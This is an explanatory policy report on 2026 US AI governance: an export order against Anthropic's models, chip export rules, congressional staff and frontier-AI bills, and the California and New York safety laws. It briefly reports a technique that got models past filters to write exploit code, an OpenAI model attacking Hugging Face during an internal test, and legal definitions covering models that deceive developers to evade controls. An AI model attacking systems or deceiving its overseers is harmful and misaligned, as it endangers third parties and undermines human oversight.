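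Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. The second ground fits the concern about the Korean company reasonably well, but it does much less to explain why ordinary users in Canada should need a licence to use Fable.

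The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. An engineer who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, probably receives technology in this sense, but an ordinary user receives only the model's answers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

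The government has two possible replies. The first is that access does give away the technology, because foreigners can use a model's answers to train a copy of it, a practice called distillation. But Harvard Law Review points out that people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as a deemed export. The second reply, which Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. He considers the government's legal authority at least plausible. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal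 ground".

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted it a week later. A court may never rule on the order, because judges are often reluctant to rule on one that has ended.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington on Sunday 14 June. An official complained to The Washington Post that the administration had asked for them on Friday morning, although the company says they had been meeting officials by video all weekend. The first talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic who could discuss the model's behaviour in detail with government specialists, took a larger part as the discussions became more technical.

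According to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first fixes and asked for more. Heads of various agencies then gradually gave their approval. That suggests the technical staff had some say over the terms of the models' return, even if, as Transformer concluded, CAISI's tests had little effect on the decision about Anthropic's models. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and four days later he removed the controls on both models.

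By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It is doubtful that the filter made anyone much safer. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some of its own much weaker ones, and all of them could write the exploit code that had caused the alarm. Anthropic ran this test itself, but Amazon's researchers had the original report and could have contradicted the result.

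The government also obtained promises about future models. Lutnick told Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" and to report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with computing power for government tests. These promises resemble the powers that AISI's supporters in Britain have wanted Parliament to grant. The US government got them from one company in under three weeks without passing a law, but a future administration may find them hard to enforce.

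The episode also affected the executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that he had delayed an earlier version because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, and that the signed order ruled out compulsory licensing. The order directed agencies to set up a voluntary system in which companies could show the government a model up to 30 days before its release, and gave officials 60 days to work out which models needed extra scrutiny. One White House official accused Anthropic of ignoring this system, although it was not yet fully in place.

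After June, companies had a strong reason to volunteer. When asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the White House's request. OpenAI objected to the practice becoming permanent. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Kessler's committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone.

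Supporters of the order can reasonably answer that a dangerous model could do harm before a public rule is ready. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the problem is the lack of a standard way to judge a model's risks and of remedies in proportion to them. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, criticized the order as disproportionate: "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty." If the government had had a smaller remedy available, it could, for example, have told Anthropic to block one kind of request while the testers worked.

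### How BIS makes a chip rule

BIS officials draft an ordinary export rule and normally clear it with the State, Defense and Energy departments. OMB may also review it before BIS publishes it in the Federal Register. The law does not require BIS to consult the public first, so BIS often issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect quickly and invites comments afterwards. The main advantage of the "is informed" letter is therefore probably that Commerce can avoid writing a general rule at all, though Rozenshtein describes the letter as a way to avoid the delay of public consultation.

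The main controls on AI chips began with letters too. In August 2022 Commerce wrote to the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, requiring licences to sell their most powerful AI chips to China. The following month Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. On 7 October BIS published rules that applied to every company. The rules were meant to stop China from using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences and An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

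The officials who drafted the October 2022 rules had to define an AI chip precisely enough for a customs inspector to recognise one. They used the chip's processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon designed a chip for China that exchanged data just slowly enough to be legal. A year later, after reading the public comments, BIS replaced the data-exchange test with one based on how much processing power a chip has for its size. It also extended licence requirements to more than 40 countries to stop companies from shipping chips to China through third parties.

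Small changes in wording can also loosen the controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China.

The November 2026 rule addressed a gap in these controls, which had let Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rent time on them in data centres abroad. BIS now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also formally ended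 the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system for chips and model weights, which the Trump administration had announced 18 months earlier that it would not enforce.

The data centres had more time to prepare than Anthropic did. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), those already renting out more computing power than the threshold got 90 days to obtain a licence. Anyone may send BIS comments until 19 January 2027. Companies can read the licence requirements and work out whether they apply to them, whereas other AI developers saw the June letter only because Bloomberg obtained it.

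The November rule also has weaknesses. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported the bill in Congress that would have given it authority over remote access. The new rule is probably easier to defend in court than the June letter, because it attaches conditions to physical chips that BIS clearly has the authority to control. But a court might still find that BIS has again claimed a power it had asked Congress for.

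BIS's announcement also credited the Treasury and the NSC with writing and directing the rule, which is strange for an agency press release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that departments disagreed about issuing the rule. If so, Commerce again signed a measure that people elsewhere in the government wanted more than Commerce did.

BIS has been asking for $301 million for enforcement instead of $122 million. At the July hearing Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. By then BIS had gone nine months without adding anyone to its blacklist of foreign buyers, the longest gap since 2008.

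### Dean Ball and David Sacks as advisers

Most people who influence these decisions from inside the White House do so as advisers. Dean Ball and David Sacks both advised the Trump administration on AI in 2025, but their influence came from very different sources.

Ball wrote a newsletter on AI policy and worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, before he joined OSTP as a senior adviser in April 2025. He was the main staff author of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July. The plan recommends more than 90 actions, on subjects from building data centres to testing models for national security risks, and names the agency responsible for many of them. Writing such a plan involves a lot of bargaining, because each agency wants to keep control of its own subject and avoid tasks it has no money for.

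He left in August, a few weeks after publication, and returned to think-tank work. In four months he had put his ideas into a document that agencies were supposed to follow, but he was not there to defend it. The pause in CAISI's public reports, for example, came less than a year after the plan had encouraged them. Later officials can usually ignore the parts of an action plan they disagree with, because it is not a law.

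Sacks had more direct influence. He is a wealthy technology investor and co-founder of the firm Craft Ventures, and Trump made him the White House's "AI and crypto czar", a title with no legal power. He served as a special government employee, a status that lets someone work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping an outside job. He could speak to the President directly, and he was one of three officials who signed the introduction to the Action Plan.

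Federal law normally forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. Sacks sold many of his investments, and the White House gave him waivers for others, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. It reasoned that his remaining interests were too small a part of his wealth to influence him. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had stakes in more than 400 companies with some connection to AI, many of which his policies could help. Democrats in Congress, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, criticised the arrangement. Sacks rejected the newspaper's account and said he had followed the ethics rules. His spokeswoman said government service had cost him money, and the White House called his expertise valuable.

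The defence has some merit, since an experienced AI investor will almost always own shares in AI companies. Stakes in young firms can also be hard to sell, although Ian Hogarth had sold his Anthropic shares. But the size of a holding relative to its owner's fortune is a poor test, because a small stake could still become very valuable if the government adopted a favourable policy. The public also could not see how much each stake was worth.

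Sacks stopped being the czar in March 2026 and moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. He was still influential enough to present the government's case in June, writing that it had issued the order "reluctantly" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". The previous October he had accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulations that suited it, which gave readers some reason to doubt that the government had been reluctant.

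### New posts and old ones

Sriram Krishnan, another investor who had advised the White House on AI, planned to leave by the end of June. Cairncross's head of policy was also leaving. That left Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House, to continue much of the work Sacks and Krishnan had begun. Baasch had worked closely with both of them, which probably mattered more than his title.

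New bodies appeared as these people left. The June executive order called for a clearinghouse where agencies would share information about software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic promised to take part. The Gold Eagle programme, which seems to be that clearinghouse, gives officials in several departments a reason to deal with each other every week, but someone still has to fix the flaws they learn about.

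On 4 October Trump announced an AI taskforce called the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported. A president can create such a taskforce in a day but cannot give it new legal powers without Congress, so its members have to rely on the powers of their own departments. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton was not on Axios' list of the people running AI policy, published less than four months earlier.

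## Congressional staff and the bills on frontier AI

Officials based the export order against Anthropic on a law that Congress had written for other purposes. By early December 2026, Congress had neither given the government a clear power to block dangerous AI models nor decided that it shouldn't have one, though members had put forward three serious proposals to regulate advanced AI. A much smaller bill, H.R. 9363, had got further. It would establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, in law, so that a new Commerce Secretary could not simply abolish it. Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI. Nobody on the House Science Committee voted against the bill, but more than five months later the full House had still not voted on it.

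### Personal and committee staff

A member of the House can employ up to 18 permanent staff, and many of them work in the member's district or deal with the public. The few who handle policy have to divide all the subjects among themselves. One aide might cover AI along with energy, banking and foreign affairs, and a junior aide can spend more than half the week answering letters from constituents. Senate offices are about three times as large on average, so their aides can specialise a little more.

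Committee staff cover narrower subjects than staff in members' personal offices and do more of the detailed work on legislation. 80,000 Hours considers committee jobs more influential on AI but harder to get. People often work first for a member who is active on AI and then move to a committee.

Each committee has separate majority and minority staffs. The chair, who comes from the majority party, sets the agenda and hires the larger staff. The ranking member, who leads the other party on the committee, hires the smaller one. When control of a chamber changes, many of the losing party's committee aides lose their jobs. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. This turnover is therefore about to happen, and Democratic chairs will be hiring from January.

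The House has had a minimum salary of $45,000 for full-time staff since 2022. In the mid-2020s, House legislative assistants earned roughly $70,000, and legislative directors, who run an office's policy work, earned a little over $100,000. Chiefs of staff earned around $170,000, close to the $174,000 that members receive. Committee staff usually earn more than personal staff with similar experience. Even so, an AI researcher would probably take a larger pay cut to work in Congress than to join AISI.

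Staff often work more than 50 hours a week when Congress is in session, and many legislative assistants leave the post within two or three years. Because of this turnover, offices keep losing people who know a subject, but junior staff can move up quickly. Someone who starts by answering the phones may become a legislative assistant in about two years. This is usually the first job with its own policy subjects. Whether those subjects include AI depends on how much the member cares about it and whether a more senior colleague already covers it.

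### From a 269-page draft to a short bill

At a hearing in January 2026, Obernolte announced the plan to put CAISI into law. The plan built on recommendations from a bipartisan House taskforce on AI that he had led in the previous Congress. He called it "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology director, supported the idea but wanted the centre to focus on technical standards.

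At that stage CAISI was one part of a much larger bill, which would also have overridden some state AI laws, known as federal preemption. Many Democrats dislike preemption, and Obernolte spent months looking for one who would accept it before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that she would override state laws only in return for the strongest possible federal standard. She also insisted that states keep their power over how people use AI, and that the preemption expire in December 2029.

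Members have to make bargains like this one themselves, because they must defend them to their parties and voters. Aides then work out how to put the bargain into legal language, normally with the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose non-partisan lawyers do much the same job as Parliamentary Counsel in Britain. Obernolte and Trahan published the result, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June.

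No published account seems to name the aides who wrote the draft, but some aides who handle AI bills are known. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides spent three days in Austin in late May on a trip paid for by a technology industry non-profit. They met executives from companies including Google and Nvidia, which were lobbying for a federal law that would override state laws. The group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative director of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

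It is unclear whether any of the travellers worked on the draft, which came out four days after they returned. The trip didn't win over Lieu, who soon joined other Democrats in rejecting the draft as a basis for talks. The trip may still have had some influence, because an aide with half a dozen subjects to cover learns from whoever has time to explain them, and technology companies can spend three days doing so.

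The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, each of which could have delayed it. The part about CAISI became H.R. 9363 and went to the Science Committee, which oversees the centre's parent agency, NIST.

CAISI's proposed total funding fell from $300 million in the June draft to $120 million in H.R. 9363. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for six years.

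### The committee vote and the withdrawn $100 million

On 25 June the Science Committee held a markup, a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. The committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to none, according to the House Science Committee Republicans' record. It also approved nine other AI bills at the meeting.

Amendments from Democrats widened the centre's work. One required it to develop standards for AI agents, and another added research into how to explain models' behaviour. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, got the committee to add the study of trends in autonomous AI research and development. Five months later AISI warned Andy Burnham about the same trend, so at least one member had understood its importance fairly early.

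Obernolte then offered an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million a year, but withdrew it before a vote. He called $20 million "insufficient", but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

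Members often propose amendments they expect to withdraw, to put a request on the record and perhaps get a promise in return. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported more funding and would work with the sponsors on the amount. He also warned against doing anything to "undermine future progress on the bill", probably because some Republicans in the full House would object to a larger sum. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. So Obernolte might have won a vote on it, but he would have gone against his own chairman for a sum that could later cause the bill to fail.

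Before a markup, the majority and minority staffs normally exchange amendments, settle the easy ones and brief their members on the rest. This lets a committee approve ten bills in one meeting, but it also makes it hard, sometimes even for members, to tell who decided what. Luz Rivas, another California Democrat, wanted to amend a separate bill on data centres so that NIST would study their effects on nearby communities. She said the majority had threatened to withdraw the bill if she offered the amendment, and that she didn't know whether Babin or staff had made that decision.

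### Permission to spend and the money itself

Even the $100 million amendment would not have given CAISI any money, because H.R. 9363 is an authorisation bill, which sets up a programme and sets how much Congress may spend on it. The Appropriations Committees write a separate appropriations bill each year to provide the money, and they can provide less than the authorised amount, or nothing.

Congress can also fund work that no law has established, as it has done by giving CAISI $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. The aides who write the Commerce Department's spending bill may therefore have more influence over CAISI's budget next year than anyone on the Science Committee. H.R. 9363 would mainly give the centre security, because a law would make it much harder for the next administration to replace it with a new one.

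### The July hearing and the wait for a vote

Obernolte brought up CAISI's funding again on 22 July, when Kratsios appeared before the Science Committee. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte said the attack showed how urgent CAISI's mission was, and that the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted the centre to be able to recruit talented people for tours of duty.

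Committee staff usually prepare for a hearing like this by writing a briefing for members and suggesting questions, but the member still has to get a useful answer from the witness. Kratsios didn't name a figure, but Obernolte now had public support from a senior Trump official, which should help with Republicans who dislike new spending. Kratsios's position had also shifted somewhat since January, when he talked mostly about standards.

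The bill then stalled. In September Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to combine several AI bills into one that could get a vote in December, Saxena reported. As of 4 December, H.R. 9363 does not appear to have had that vote. The leaders of the House majority decide which bills reach the floor, and a unanimous committee vote doesn't oblige them to choose this one. The Science Committee had also approved nine AI bills in one day in September 2024 (Hendrix, 2024, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*), but the centre still had no basis in law two years later.

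Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire. A member could reintroduce H.R. 9363, and staff could reuse the text and the amendments that both parties have accepted. But the committee would have to vote again, under a Democratic chair with a different majority staff.

### Why so much passes inside the defence bill

Fewer than about one in ten bills becomes law. Time for debate is short, especially in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate if an opponent wants to prolong it. Leaders save much of that time for bills they think Congress has to pass, such as those that fund the government and the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. A provision in the defence bill needs no separate debate, and members who oppose it can try to stop it at the final vote only by voting against the whole bill.

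For example, a law that helps companies and the government share information about cyberattacks expires on 11 December 2026, and the House put a section into its defence bill that would extend it to 2035. In November, 35 business associations asked the leaders of the Armed Services Committees to keep that section in the final version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Members were also circulating provisions to restrict exports of AI chips to China through the same bill. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

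Members make these requests and their leaders settle the most contentious ones, but committee staff do much of the work of comparing the House and Senate versions and negotiating a single text. An aide who has a short, finished provision ready when negotiations begin has an advantage over one who is still arguing about definitions.

The defence bill can also stall. Senate Democrats blocked debate on it in July over the size of the budget and military action against Iran. Its future was still uncertain after the election, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). There is no public sign that the bill will include H.R. 9363.

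### The committees that matter for AI

No single committee is in charge of AI, so an aide's influence depends partly on which part of the subject their committee controls.

| Committee | Why it matters for AI |
|---|---|
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Oversees NIST and therefore CAISI |
| House Energy and Commerce | Covers commercial regulation and consumer protection; has the FRONTIER Act |
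| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Covers AI research and industry standards |
| House Homeland Security | Covers the cyber defence of civilian agencies and infrastructure |
| House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking | Oversee export controls, including those on chips |
| Armed Services, in both chambers | Oversee military AI and write the annual defence bill |
| Intelligence, in both chambers | Cover cyber intelligence and competition with China |
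| Judiciary, in both chambers | Cover copyright and legal harms such as deepfakes |
| Appropriations, in both chambers | Decide how much money agencies such as CAISI and BIS receive |

A single AI committee could save sponsors from having to split up their bills. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out creating one. Lau and colleagues report that some of the Democrats about to lead existing committees have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction over AI. Those members have waited years to become chairs, and AI is now one of the most popular subjects to oversee.

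### Three stronger proposals

H.R. 9363 is mainly about the testing centre, while three other proposals would regulate AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

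| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who would check models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Outside review, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before a model's release | Government safety standards, which models must meet |
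| Stage in early December 2026 | Original bill in committee; revision lacks its Republican co-author | Introduced | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm other people. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities and maintain human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. To do this, CAISI would need far more than $20 million a year and far more people who could tell whether a company was complying.

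Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, which would be quick, they would begin around the end of 2028, possibly well after the acceleration that AISI warned Burnham about. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the testing system that would show when one was needed would not yet be in place.

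Trahan's FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It grew out of the June draft, and she and Obernolte introduced it the day after the July hearing. By then they had narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill addressed. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft. The July version would still have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In November Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep stricter rules. Obernolte has not signed on to it.

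Trahan may have judged that she needed Obernolte less after the election, since Democrats will have a large majority in the House. But they will hold only 56 seats in the Senate, so they will need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes. A bill that keeps every state law may easily win Democrats' support but still fail because it lacks those four Republican votes.

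The White House is moving ahead of Congress. Its Super Intelligence Force has given developers of advanced AI until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. If developers comply, Congress may end up writing existing practice into law, which is usually easier than creating a system from scratch.

### Whether Congress knows enough to legislate

People often complain that Congress does not understand AI well enough to regulate it, and Congress has given up some of its expertise. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had studied new technologies for members, and the new Republican majority in the House cut committee staff by about a third. Roughly ten years ago Travis Moore, who founded a fellowship that places technologists in congressional offices, could find only seven people with formal technical training among some 3,500 legislative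 aides. His count was informal, and Congress does not seem to publish a more recent one.

Aides can get help from two agencies that work for Congress. The Congressional Research Service has about 600 staff, who answer questions in confidence and explain the law and the options without recommending any. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has more than 3,000 staff and mostly audits federal programmes, but since 2019 it has also had a dedicated science and technology team. At the June markup, the Science Committee approved an amendment from Obernolte that would have GAO study liquid cooling for AI computers. Such studies tend to take many months, so they are of limited use to an aide who has to explain a new model to a member the next day.

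The effect of thin expertise shows most clearly in the details of bills. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began during one of OpenAI's internal tests, with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. Excluding tests is reasonable because companies routinely provoke dangerous behaviour in them on purpose, but an aide who knew the field well would probably have added an exception for tests that get out of control.

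AI companies are willing to supply the expertise that congressional staff lack. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft of a federal AI law, which would require safety tests, public reports and regular outside reviews. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. These limits may be reasonable, but they would protect Anthropic as well as other companies, and an aide needs to know a good deal about AI to judge whether anyone could prove such a risk in court before the harm happened.

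Still, Congress has passed so little mostly because of competition for floor time, the division of AI among so many committees and the argument over state laws, rather than ignorance. Obernolte knows the subject better than most people who regulate it anywhere, yet his least controversial bill has been waiting since June. The SAFE AI Act was written with enough understanding of automated research to propose limits on it. More technical staff would probably give Congress better bills, but those bills would face the same delays.

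## State lawmakers who wrote AI laws and then ran for Congress

California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, while Congress has not. The laws' main authors were Scott Wiener, a California state senator, and Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member. Both gave up some of the toughest provisions to get their laws signed, and both ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026. Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in November. Bores lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, after AI-related groups spent about $29 million for and against him.

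### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the California legislature in 2024. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an official summary of his later bill, SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A new Board of Frontier Models would have checked that they complied.

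Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out models by the cost and computing power of their training, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also opposed applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

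Newsom then set up an expert group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the former state Supreme Court judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their June 2025 report found growing evidence of risks such as AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. It did not endorse any bill, but recommended that companies publish more about their safety work, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener built SB 53 around those recommendations, making the bill hard for the governor to reject. Newsom signed it in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

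Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model before release. About every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of the risks from models it uses internally, which could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release. The law protects employees who report dangers and launches planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

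Wiener gave up the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the new board. His office had described a version of SB 53 in which the Attorney General could update the definition of a large developer as technology changed. That power was dropped while the legislature was considering the bill, and under the final version the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

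SB 53 still singles out models by the computing power used to train them, which was one of Newsom's main complaints about SB 1047, so that complaint cannot fully explain his veto of the earlier bill. He probably objected more to the strict duties that came with the threshold than to the threshold itself.

The groups behind SB 53 argued that it required very little of large companies beyond what they already did voluntarily. That helped win support for the bill, but it is also the bill's main weakness. A company that breaks its own safety plan now faces a fine, which is a real change from a voluntary promise. But the company writes the plan, so it can avoid the fine by promising less. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large under the law.

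### The RAISE Act and the governor's conditions

Bores has a graduate degree in computer science and used to work at the data company Palantir. His Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed both houses of the New York legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature passed the changes, known as chapter amendments, and Hochul signed them in March 2026.

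The changes brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the earlier duties. The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not require it to hire an auditor.

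The state also lost some access to companies' documents. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill let the Attorney General read a company's full safety plan, including the parts removed from the public version. Under the final law, companies must keep the removed parts for five years, and officials would have to write another rule before they could routinely ask for the plans.

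| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 calculations | The same |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
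| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who pays for oversight | Mainly the state budget | The large developers |

Bores won some provisions that Wiener had not. New York's law sets a three-day reporting deadline, requires large developers to tell the state who owns them, and makes them share the cost of the office that oversees them. That funding protects the office from the kind of budget argument that has kept CAISI small.

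But the law defines an incident narrowly. The definition mostly covers events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A near miss counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. Deception during a test meant to provoke it doesn't count. If the law had been in force in July, OpenAI might not have had to tell New York that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face.

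Neither law lets an official stop the release of a dangerous model. Both lawmakers were probably still right to accept the terms they got, because the 2024 veto had left California with no such law. The laws' definitions may also spread, since Anthropic's draft federal law uses the same thresholds for harm.

### The people behind the two laws

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means suggesting the idea, helping to draft the bill and finding supporters and witnesses. SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The last had also co-sponsored SB 1047, according to its *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). So some of the people who worked on SB 53 had already seen what the governor would not accept. A job at a sponsor can involve as much drafting as a job in government.

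A state legislator's few aides can't do that much specialist work. They decide which of the sponsors' ideas the author can defend, negotiate changes with opponents such as the California Chamber of Commerce, and track votes. The final stage moves fast. The Assembly amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025 and passed it a week later, 45 to 7. The official summary for senators still included a statement from Wiener's office that companies would report incidents to the Attorney General, although the amended bill had them report to the Office of Emergency Services. Staff who write these summaries have a quiet influence, since many members probably read little else about a bill before they vote.

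The governor's staff may have the most influence, because they advise on what the governor will sign. In New York they could demand changes after the legislature had voted. Micah Lasher, who later beat Bores, had been Governor Hochul's director of policy.

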